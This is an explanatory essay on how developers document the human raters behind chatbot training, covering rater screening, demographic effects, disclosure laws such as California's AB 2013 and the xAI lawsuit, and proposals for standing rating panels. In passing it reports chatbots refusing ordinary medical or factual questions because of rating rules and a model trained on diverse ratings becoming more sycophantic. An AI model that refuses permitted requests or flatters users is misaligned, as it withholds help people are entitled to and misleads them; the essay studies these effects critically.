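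The 70% agreement figure describes only the people who passed the screening. The form doesn't show whether the 250 who failed, a fifth of those who started, were careless or had a different view of harm. If eight of the 20 gold labels tested the rule about doses, a pharmacist who disagreed with that rule but got everything else right would have scored 12 and lost the job. An outsider would need the gold labels to tell whether the screening could exclude people for this kind of disagreement.

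The form also doesn't show whether the 40 older raters, who may well take more medicines than the rest, judged differently, because it gives their number but doesn't connect it to their ratings. Bender and colleagues advise developers to report demographics only for the dataset as a whole, because details attached to individual raters could identify them. But this also prevents outsiders from testing whether raters' backgrounds affected their ratings.

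The form also can't show whether the dose rule is good medicine, which would take medical evidence, or how much these ratings changed the finished chatbot, which may have learned from other pools as well. If a rater changes her mind after training starts, the developer could at best delete her ratings from the dataset, and the model would keep whatever it had learned from them. Outsiders also have to trust the developer that the entries are true.

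### Do demographics explain ratings?

Publishing raters' ages and nationalities is most useful if people of different ages and nationalities rate differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) that much of the work on AI safety had neglected such differences, and they provide data for studying them. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, one part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to get unsafe replies from a chatbot. The 173 raters came from the US and India, balanced by gender, and each question has about 72 responses on average.

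The number of responses per item matters as much as the mix of raters. One conversation ends with the chatbot telling someone, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this was unsafe for any reason, and from their 72 answers a researcher can see how opinion divides and whether it divides by country or gender. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, so demographic information could not reveal a division of opinion on any one of them.

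More recently, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that found clear differences between groups. The 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be objectionable.

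Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and 20.9% less stereotypically biased. Conservatives found them 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did. Black raters found them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did. These percentages probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, which is what this kind of statistical model estimates, rather than differences in points on a scale.

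Ali and colleagues tested whether ratings of each of the five qualities differed by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and found statistically significant differences in only seven of the 20 combinations. Politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, the quality closest to harm. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44.

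The differences carried over into trained models. Models trained on feedback from liberal raters scored 5.0 percentage points better than models trained on feedback from conservative raters. The gap was 4.7 points in favor of white over Black raters and 3.4 points in favor of female over male raters. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, and a better score meant less toxic or more emotionally aware responses. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they still depend on how it applies those terms.

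*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found very little difference between demographic groups of raters. Ten of its 550 raters judged each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is scared of layoffs should admit it to her frightened team. In the dilemmas that tested empathy, raters in the US, in England and elsewhere all supported the empathetic option 42% of the time. Women supported it 41% of the time and men 43%. The youngest group, aged 18 to 34, supported it slightly more often, at 47%, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

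This is weaker evidence against group differences than it looks. About 93% of the ratings came from the US or England, and recommending a course of action isn't the same as judging whether an answer is harmful. The comparison also uses averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which could hide disagreements. Suppose women always favoured the empathetic option in dilemmas about work and never in dilemmas about home, and men did the opposite. If there were equal numbers of each, both groups would average 50% but disagree on every dilemma. This is an extreme case, but smaller differences could cancel out in the same way.

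In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict individual ratings. They started with models that learn how each rater labels toxic text, then added components for the raters' demographic groups. This didn't significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what holds for a group on average must hold for its members. This was a hard test, though, because demographic information may add little to a model already trained on each rater's own labels.

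Large surveys can find real group differences even when demographics barely help predict any one person's ratings. In a pool of 500 women and 500 men, for example, 55% of the women and 45% of the men might call an answer harmful. Guessing each person's rating from gender alone would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But if the developer uses majority rule, a pool of only women would label the answer harmful, and a pool of only men would label it harmless. Since training can amplify small majorities, a modest difference between groups could have a large effect on what the model does.

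Demographic fields are worth having, but they are a poor guide to why raters chose as they did. They are mainly useful for exposing gaps, such as a pool with almost nobody over 65. To show whether a gap matters, the developer would have to compare how different groups rated the same answers and publish the comparison. The CrowdWorkSheets questions about disagreement are meant for this purpose.

Experience may matter more than the usual demographic categories. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Raters with ties to the community judged the tweets quite differently from graduate students in social work who had training for the task. Expertise can also mislead raters. In another study they cite, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to report that a text stated a medical relationship when it didn't, because they already knew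 the relationship was real. A pharmacist in the medication pool might overlook a missing warning because she would never need it herself.

### The client's instructions

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang criticise the focus on who the raters are. During several weeks of fieldwork at two companies whose workers label images, they found that clients and managers decide what the categories mean and that workers mostly accept this. If so, blaming biased labels on the workers' backgrounds overlooks the people with the most control over the labels.

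Raters also defer to clients for reasons besides work pressure. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) write that workers assume the client knows best because the client supplied the data and the labels, even though the workers often know little about what the data is for. Workers also have a financial reason to guess the client's view correctly. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, often because the instructions were unclear.

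The criticism is convincing for pools such as InstructGPT's, where OpenAI chose raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. It's less convincing when a developer wants the raters' own opinions. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked raters which option was better "in your opinion", and Ali and colleagues defined each quality but left the judgment to the participants. Neither experiment had two groups rate the same answers under two different sets of instructions, so neither can settle whether instructions matter more than identity. A developer could test this cheaply in the medication example by dropping the rule about doses for half the raters and checking whether the ratings differed more between the two versions of the guide or between the groups of people using them.

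In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli and another group of colleagues propose that workers help write the documentation. Workers know things that a developer may leave out or never notice. A contractor, for example, told 404 Media that Project Lily's guidelines had contradicted one another. The medication raters might report that reviewers kept correcting people who approved an answer that included a dose, or that version 2 of the guide had given the opposite instruction.

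Raters depend on the company they would be describing, and many have signed confidentiality agreements, so they may not speak freely. Bender and colleagues recommend that an outsider interview a member of the project to prepare a data statement. If the outsider also interviewed raters without their managers present, the statement would probably be more candid than a form that the company and its workers filled in together.

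### Asking raters where they stand

The standard forms describe a rater with the same few facts for every judgment she makes. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead asked raters which parts of their background mattered to each judgment, a method they call reflexive annotating.

Thirty crowdworkers took part in the study, and five of them gave interviews afterwards. The participants first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages in each that had seemed fair or unfair, labelled them with terms such as "gender" or "class", and explained the connection.

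Participants often drew on different parts of their background when judging different advertisements. One Black woman drew on her gender when she criticised the job advertisement for referring to a male-dominated executive team. She drew on both her race and gender when she criticised the beauty advertisement, because it seemed to treat skin that isn't white as inferior. A table of demographics would have listed her race and gender in both cases without showing which had mattered. Another participant first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that asking for native English speakers would exclude people who spoke English fluently as a second language.

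The labels were not always reliable. One woman explained that the beauty advertisement would make people on low incomes feel excluded, but labelled her comment "gender". Some people wrote almost nothing, including a man who wrote only "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as choosing not to put more effort or emotion into the task, although these participants may also have been in a hurry. Others found it upsetting to recall childhood experiences or uncomfortable to discuss their own privilege. Detailed personal explanations could also make raters easier to identify.

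The study was small, and the texts chosen for it were full of cues about gender, so it can't show how often people's backgrounds affect more routine judgments. It also didn't test whether the explanations were accurate. People may decide that a text is unfair and only afterwards look for something in their own lives to explain that judgment.

The method takes a manageable amount of time and money for contested tasks. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts and earned £9 an hour, so each text took about 16 minutes and cost £2.40. At that pace, applying the method to one answer for each of the 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's raters ranked would take 8,800 hours, or five and a half working weeks for each of the 40 raters. That is a lot for a routine task, and Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method selectively where the stakes are high.

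Before the exercise could help to explain a commercial chatbot, the developer would need to add a label for following instructions. Arzberger and colleagues encouraged participants to follow their intuition, so every label on their list was an aspect of the rater's identity. If they answered honestly, many of the medication raters would say they marked an answer harmful because the guide told them to.

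## Whether companies disclose, and what the law requires

No law requires a company to fill in a data statement or CrowdWorkSheets. Outsiders depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish and on a few broader laws about training data. Academic researchers have more reason than companies to describe their raters, since reviewers can ask for missing details, but their papers often omit what the raters were paid and what instructions they received.

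### How well researchers describe their raters

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers from the main conferences and a leading journal in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. They searched for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and ended up with 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. These papers contained 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote something.

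An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in 26 categories for every task. To check the model, the researchers coded another 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 80% of the time, about as often as two of the researchers had originally matched each other.

The share of tasks for which papers gave each detail changed as follows:

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
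|---|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether raters received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| The rating instructions themselves | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training for raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Readers can usually find out where the raters came from, but not what the researchers told them to do. The second row overstates how often papers disclose pay, because the model recorded raters as unpaid whenever authors rated their own data, even if the paper never mentioned money. A specific pay rate is a better measure of disclosure, and fewer than a third of recent tasks have one reported. The figures for training may understate disclosure, since some of the papers that mention no training may have had none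 to report.

The search terms favoured papers that explicitly mention human raters, so reporting across the whole field is probably worse. The human coders agreed closely on pay and demographics but less often on whether a paper had released its instructions, so that row is less certain.

Papers about hate speech, bias and other subjective matters were not systematically better documented than the rest, although raters' backgrounds can matter a great deal in such work. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset. This suggests that RLHF, where raters also judge a model's output, may be poorly documented too.

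Kunilovskaya and colleagues use a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. In a few sentences, the paper says that fourteen raters hired through Upwork labelled 15,000 comments for online attacks, gives the raters' ages, genders, nationalities and languages, and reports that all three raters of a comment agreed only 49% of the time. It also explains that the raters had to apply the guidelines rather than their own beliefs.

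In 2022, NLP conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, raters and ethics. Reporting had been improving since 2018, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement, and suggest it may have formalised habits that were already spreading. With only four years of data on each side of the change and no comparison group, they can't rule out that reporting would have stalled without the checklist. Still, the result should discourage anyone who expects a checklist alone to change behaviour.

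### What AI companies publish

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Three of the indicators concern the people who produce training data:

- **Sources.** Which five sources supplied the most new human-generated data?
- **Instructions.** What instructions did the developer give for producing it?
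- **Working conditions.** How does the developer compensate the workers, where are they, and what labour protections do they have?

Ratings presumably count as human-generated data, although the wording better fits people who write example answers. The definitions don't cover how a company screened its raters, how much the raters disagreed or how the company combined their ratings. A company could probably earn all three points and still leave out most of what an outsider would need to trace a refusal to its source.

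IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100. The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, scored lowest, with 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American companies in this middle group want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

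These totals are a poor measure of how openly a company discusses its raters, because they also cover topics such as water use and government contracts. A company earns points for disclosing which behaviours its model permits or prohibits, but that policy may differ from the guide its raters used. If the policy let a chatbot explain common drug doses but the guide told raters to mark such answers harmful, the reward model would learn from the guide.

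The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They also had to gather the information on six companies themselves, whereas every company scored in 2024 had submitted its own report.

Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators may have lowered some companies' scores more than others', but they probably don't explain all of the difference. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

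Disclosure improved in 2024, and human labour was one of the three areas in which companies released the most new information. But several of them said that they used no human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but doesn't help the public understand the companies that do use raters.

### California's training data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets online. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, how it serves the system's purpose, how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

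Two of the twelve topics directly concern ratings. Developers must describe the types of data, including the types of labels they used. They must also disclose any cleaning or processing, which could include removing raters who failed a test, and its purpose. According to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*, the legal definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning. RLHF is a form of fine-tuning, so the law probably covers datasets of ratings. But none of the topics covers who the raters were, what they earned or what instructions they had.

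The developer of the imaginary medication chatbot could write: "20,000 chatbot answers, which human reviewers labelled harmful or not harmful. We removed unreliable reviewers to improve quality." This summary might well be enough to cover the dataset's labels and cleaning, but it would leave out the rule about doses, the 20 gold labels and the 250 people who failed them. A pharmacist who disagreed with the dose rule would appear in it as an unreliable reviewer.

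Real summaries can be just as brief. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad sources: public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the summary groups data across OpenAI's systems and names "human trainers" as one source. A user can learn that people helped to train ChatGPT, but not which of them shaped a particular model or what OpenAI told them.

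AB 2013 doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary should be, and it contains no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, a state assembly committee expected enforcement to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that laws of this kind can fall short in three ways, which it calls the specification, enforcement and outcome gaps. AB 2013 has an obvious specification gap, since a company can comply without saying much about its raters. Enforcement won't close that gap if the law doesn't require the missing information. A better summary alone wouldn't close the outcome gap, because someone must also be able to use it.

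### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its own the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments. The first is that the law takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. The second is that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The third is that it is too vague to follow, because it doesn't say which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

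On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains his reasons in detail. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't claimed that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

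The judge concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI product to use. American courts let governments regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech argument, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. He was also unconvinced that "dataset" was too vague, since xAI used the word throughout its own complaint.

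xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They referred to the court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. This appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so it won't settle the constitutional questions.

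The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the free-speech institute's brief supporting the law. The institute argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that courts should be relatively lenient towards laws that require companies to give accurate information about their products.

A California victory wouldn't necessarily protect a law that required companies to publish their rating instructions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which xAI cites in its motion, the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against part of another California law. That law made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought these reports went beyond commercial speech because they forced a company to reveal its opinions on controversial subjects. Instructions on which political jokes raters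 should mark as harmful resemble those reports more closely than a list of data sources does. A law that covered only pay, the number of raters and how ratings are combined would probably be easier to defend.

### What Europe's regulators can see

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request.

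The European Commission's template for the public summary mostly sorts data by origin: public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It has no section for the instructions raters received or for how the company combined their ratings.

Annex XI of the Act goes further, requiring technical documentation to cover how the developer obtained, selected and curated its data, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe how they adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. Annex XI doesn't name raters or rating instructions, but a regulator could reasonably say that a developer can't explain RLHF without describing them.

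So a regulator might learn why the medication developer adopted its rule about doses, while a patient who couldn't get an answer from the chatbot would see only that the developer used labelled data. Disclosure to a regulator could still produce accountability in Bovens's sense, with the regulator as the forum. The regulator could also publish its conclusions without publishing the documents. But the patient would depend on the regulator to take an interest in ratings, and would have trouble finding out whether it had.

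Companies were slow to comply even with the duty to publish a summary, which had applied since August 2025. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported on 24 March that only four providers had published one, all for small or open-source models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* says developers used to be more open about their data but became secretive to gain an advantage over competitors and avoid legal liability.

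The March count was taken before the Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, so it shows how companies behaved when they faced little risk of a penalty. Some of the same companies had responded faster in California. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries there by January, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI. California's vaguer standard may have made that easier.

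### What and why

Orr doubts that longer summaries would do much for accountability. He argues that people can know what is in a dataset without knowing why it is there or how anyone could challenge it. Companies make decisions about data through trial and error, and early decisions affect later ones. When they document the dataset afterwards, they describe an orderly process, so readers cannot see that someone could have decided differently.

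His argument draws on *The social construction of datasets*, in which Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators and found that they took shortcuts in compiling datasets and checking their quality, had limited resources, and felt ambivalent about who was accountable for the result. A formal summary is unlikely to mention any of this. For example, few companies would write that they used five raters per answer because they couldn't afford ten.

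Orr's examples include web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own, but the public doesn't know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, English-language pages from established institutions. A company can accurately describe its training data as "public internet data" without revealing which choices it made.

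Suppose the medication developer published its complete form. A pharmacist could object to the dose rule but would have to guess its purpose. If she knew that the developer had added it after a user took a double dose of the wrong tablet, she could propose a narrower rule for the most dangerous drugs. If she knew that the developer had copied it from an older project without discussion, she could point out that nobody had ever defended it.

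Orr's criticism fits AB 2013 slightly less well than he suggests, because the law requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. But a company can answer both with phrases like "to improve safety", which could justify almost any choice of data or cleaning method.

A requirement to publish reasons could produce the same kind of vague writing, because a company that can tidy up the history of its dataset can also invent a respectable motive for it. Records made at the time of the decision, such as dated versions of the rating instructions with a note on each change, would be harder to tidy up. These records should be fairly easy to keep for rater pools. Unlike text scraped from the web, ratings are produced under written instructions, which already contain many of the decisions Orr wants to see and sometimes the reasons for them.

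A summary of contents can still be useful. The pharmacist needs to know that raters judged medical answers before she can ask about the dose rule, and even in its brief summary, OpenAI confirms that human trainers are involved.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies can reply that disclosure would help their competitors. In its motion, xAI argues that AI models are only as good as their data, so developers spend heavily to find good sources their competitors aren't using. It says consumers care about how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about its training, while rivals could use those details to copy the model. In its appeal, it adds that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

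California answers that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In PPC Land's paraphrase, Judge Bernal thought it "strained credulity" to claim that no consumer could use information about training data to evaluate a model. Both sides may be partly right, because a summary general enough to protect every secret may be too general to help many consumers.

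The trade-secret argument is much stronger for some information about raters than for the rest. A competitor that obtained the criteria professionals wrote for judging financial analysis, for example, could avoid much of the cost of hiring its own experts. The number of raters, their pay and the countries they live in would be far less useful to a competitor, because it could find its own raters through the same recruiters.

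Publishing the instructions that raters receive about values would reveal less than publishing a list of secret data sources. A competitor might like to know exactly how OpenAI tells raters to recognise flattery, but people who use a chatbot every day can already see roughly how much it flatters them. The public also has the strongest interest in these instructions. OpenAI described its raters' instructions in the InstructGPT paper, which shows that a developer can explain its instructions without publishing its data. It doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless today, when far more money is at stake.

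A company could also object that people would game the system if they knew the rules. This is true of gold labels, because raters who could look up the 20 answers in advance could pass the test without paying attention. The developer could avoid this by publishing the gold labels after it stopped using them, as schools do with old exam papers. An outsider could then check whether the labels tested attention or agreement with a disputed rule.

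Gaming is a more serious worry for instructions about dangerous requests. A guide that showed exactly where raters should draw the line on questions about explosives might help someone phrase a question that stayed just inside it. The worry is weak for the dose rule, because a user who knew it could do little except read the leaflet that came with the tablets. The developer could publish most of the guide and withhold the dangerous examples.

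If the company alone decides what to withhold, it could label anything embarrassing as dangerous or secret. It should at least have to list the subjects of the passages it withholds and show the full text to a regulator, who could order it to publish any passage that doesn't need protection.

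## Standing panels with known members

A published guide shows which rules raters were supposed to follow, but raters also have to judge cases that the guide doesn't settle. A standing panel would decide those cases, with members who serve fixed terms and are chosen by the developer under public rules.

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for a standing panel of raters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) comes closest on who should give feedback. It suggests borrowing the methods used for citizens' assemblies, which are groups of ordinary people who resemble the population and meet to discuss a public question. Alternatively, the people an AI system affects could elect representatives, or pass their right to give feedback to someone they trust.

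In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a standing body of 100 randomly selected Americans, though they wouldn't rate anything. After a three-month briefing, they would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", or sets of principles for training a model. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. Companies could ignore the choice, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three. Governments have some experience with permanent bodies of this kind. Claudia Chwalisz, who has written about local AI governance (Verhulst and Chwalisz 2024), helped to design permanent citizens' assemblies in Paris, Brussels and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium.

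A panel of raters could combine these ideas. Suppose a developer picks 500 people by lottery to judge contested answers, such as the threatening message to the landlord. They serve for two years, a quarter of the seats change every six months, and each member works four hours a month. The developer would have to decide how much to reveal about individual members. It could publish their names, identify them by code, or describe them only as a group.

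### Codes instead of names

The best example of codes is PRISM, an academic dataset from late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each from the UK and the US meant to match the census. Participants described their backgrounds and values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked to 21 language models on subjects they chose and rated the answers. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good answer was.

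Each of the 68,371 ratings has a persistent pseudonym, a code that links it to the same person's other ratings and survey answers without giving a name. With such codes, an outsider could check whether the hypothetical medication developer's 40 older raters judged differently from the rest, or whether people who say they want honesty rate flattery highly. Linking a person's answers also makes it easier to work out who they are.

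PRISM's participants made no decisions for any company, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later used their ratings to adjust a small open model from Meta. In 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of the original participants to compare four versions of the model without knowing which was which. Participants picked the opening answer from the version trained on everyone's pooled ratings as the best in 28.5% of trials, and the original model's in 22%.

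The models trained on PRISM ratings were also half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, as judged by another AI model. OpenAI's Project Lily raters have instructions to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy. A diverse panel that rates answers by taste could therefore teach a chatbot to flatter people, even if most members would say they don't want flattery. The developer should probably ask the panel directly how much flattery is acceptable, as well as collecting ratings.

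### Experts with names

Publishing raters' names is most useful when the raters provide evidence about facts. If twelve pharmacists settled doubtful answers about doses and the developer named them, a patient could check their qualifications and find out whether any of them advised a drug company. If the developer identified them only by codes, the patient would have to trust whoever had checked these things.

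Meta's Oversight Board illustrates the strengths and limits of a panel of named experts, although it reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms and doesn't rate AI answers. Its members are publicly known, so people can question them and look into their interests. But Frazier points out that the lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures on the board have no direct connection to the platforms' users. The board also receives far more appeals than it can handle, and observers have complained that it picks cases that are in the news.

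Publishing people's names doesn't make them independent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave, lists its authors. Readers know whom to ask about it, but the lead authors work for Anthropic. The company has also talked to philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, which leaves it free to disregard them.

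A panel of experts would need public rules on conflicts of interest, and someone other than the developer should choose at least some of its members. Named members risk harassment, which is a reason to name only people whose qualifications the public needs to check.

### Samples of the public

Ordinary citizens don't need qualifications, so the public mostly needs to know how the developer chose them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults for rules that a chatbot should follow. A survey company matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family.

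Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement's score is the product of its agreement rates in each opinion group, which protects the smaller group much better than majority rule does. If one group contains two thirds of the participants and 90% of it supports a statement, but only half of the other group does, overall support is 77% but the score is just 0.45. A statement that 86% of each group supports would score 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would get in.

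The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, but put more emphasis on impartiality and helping people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each set of rules and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

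The experiment shows that a company can turn public input into a working model, but not that the public was in charge. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which submissions were irrelevant, and set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Anthropic used the public's constitution for an experimental model and its own for the version of Claude that customers had at the time.

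OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) was closer to ordinary rating. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The true agreement between the public and the document could be lower, because the model that applied it had learned from human preferences.

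OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. In that review, OpenAI considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether a looser rule would permit large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason to overrule participants, but they had no chance to respond to it, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them.

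Meta's Community Forums involve more discussion. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US took part in the 2023 forum on generative AI. They debated with one another and questioned experts. Afterwards, most were willing to let chatbots seem human and use past conversations, as long as users knew about it. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) writes that the forums can "inform our long-term approaches", but does not commit Meta to acting on any of the results.

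The latest forum, in November 2025, brought together six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, and 503 people from India and the US. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were wary of letting AI agents handle risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to give final approval. Meta calls the exercise "public consultation", which is accurate because Meta kept the final decision for itself, as did OpenAI.

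### What a lasting membership adds

A second 404 Media investigation shows the trouble with large, shifting pools most clearly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for having AI do their work. One contractor said that people in a group of thousands did this "all the time". Another, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they can't show how common either practice is.

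The contractor who sabotaged the ratings doubted that it made much difference, and on average it probably didn't. If 90% of honest raters prefer an answer and 5% of the pool always picks the worse one, support for it falls only from 90% to about 86%. But when a single rater judges each comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT, every sabotaged comparison is wrong and there is no second rating to expose it.

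Repeated judgments from the same person make sabotage easy to detect. On 40 two-option questions where 90% of other raters agree, an honest rater would match the majority about 36 times, and someone choosing at random about 20 times. The chance of a random chooser matching 30 or more is roughly one in a thousand. This only works for clear questions, because on contested ones a person with unusual opinions would look like a saboteur.

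A company could run this test without a standing panel. Its raters are paid, so it already knows who they are and could link their work internally. 404 Media's findings are better evidence of how little some raters care about the result. One of the contractors who lost their jobs told Cox that the work brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. People who serve for two years and see the effects of their decisions might take more care, although nobody has tested this for AI ratings.

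A panel would also need fairer rules for removing people. One document that Cox obtained told reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because raters who knew the signs could hide them. That makes sense for catching cheats, but a developer that could remove panel members without giving a reason could remove people whose opinions it disliked. An independent person should hear the evidence and decide whether to remove a member.

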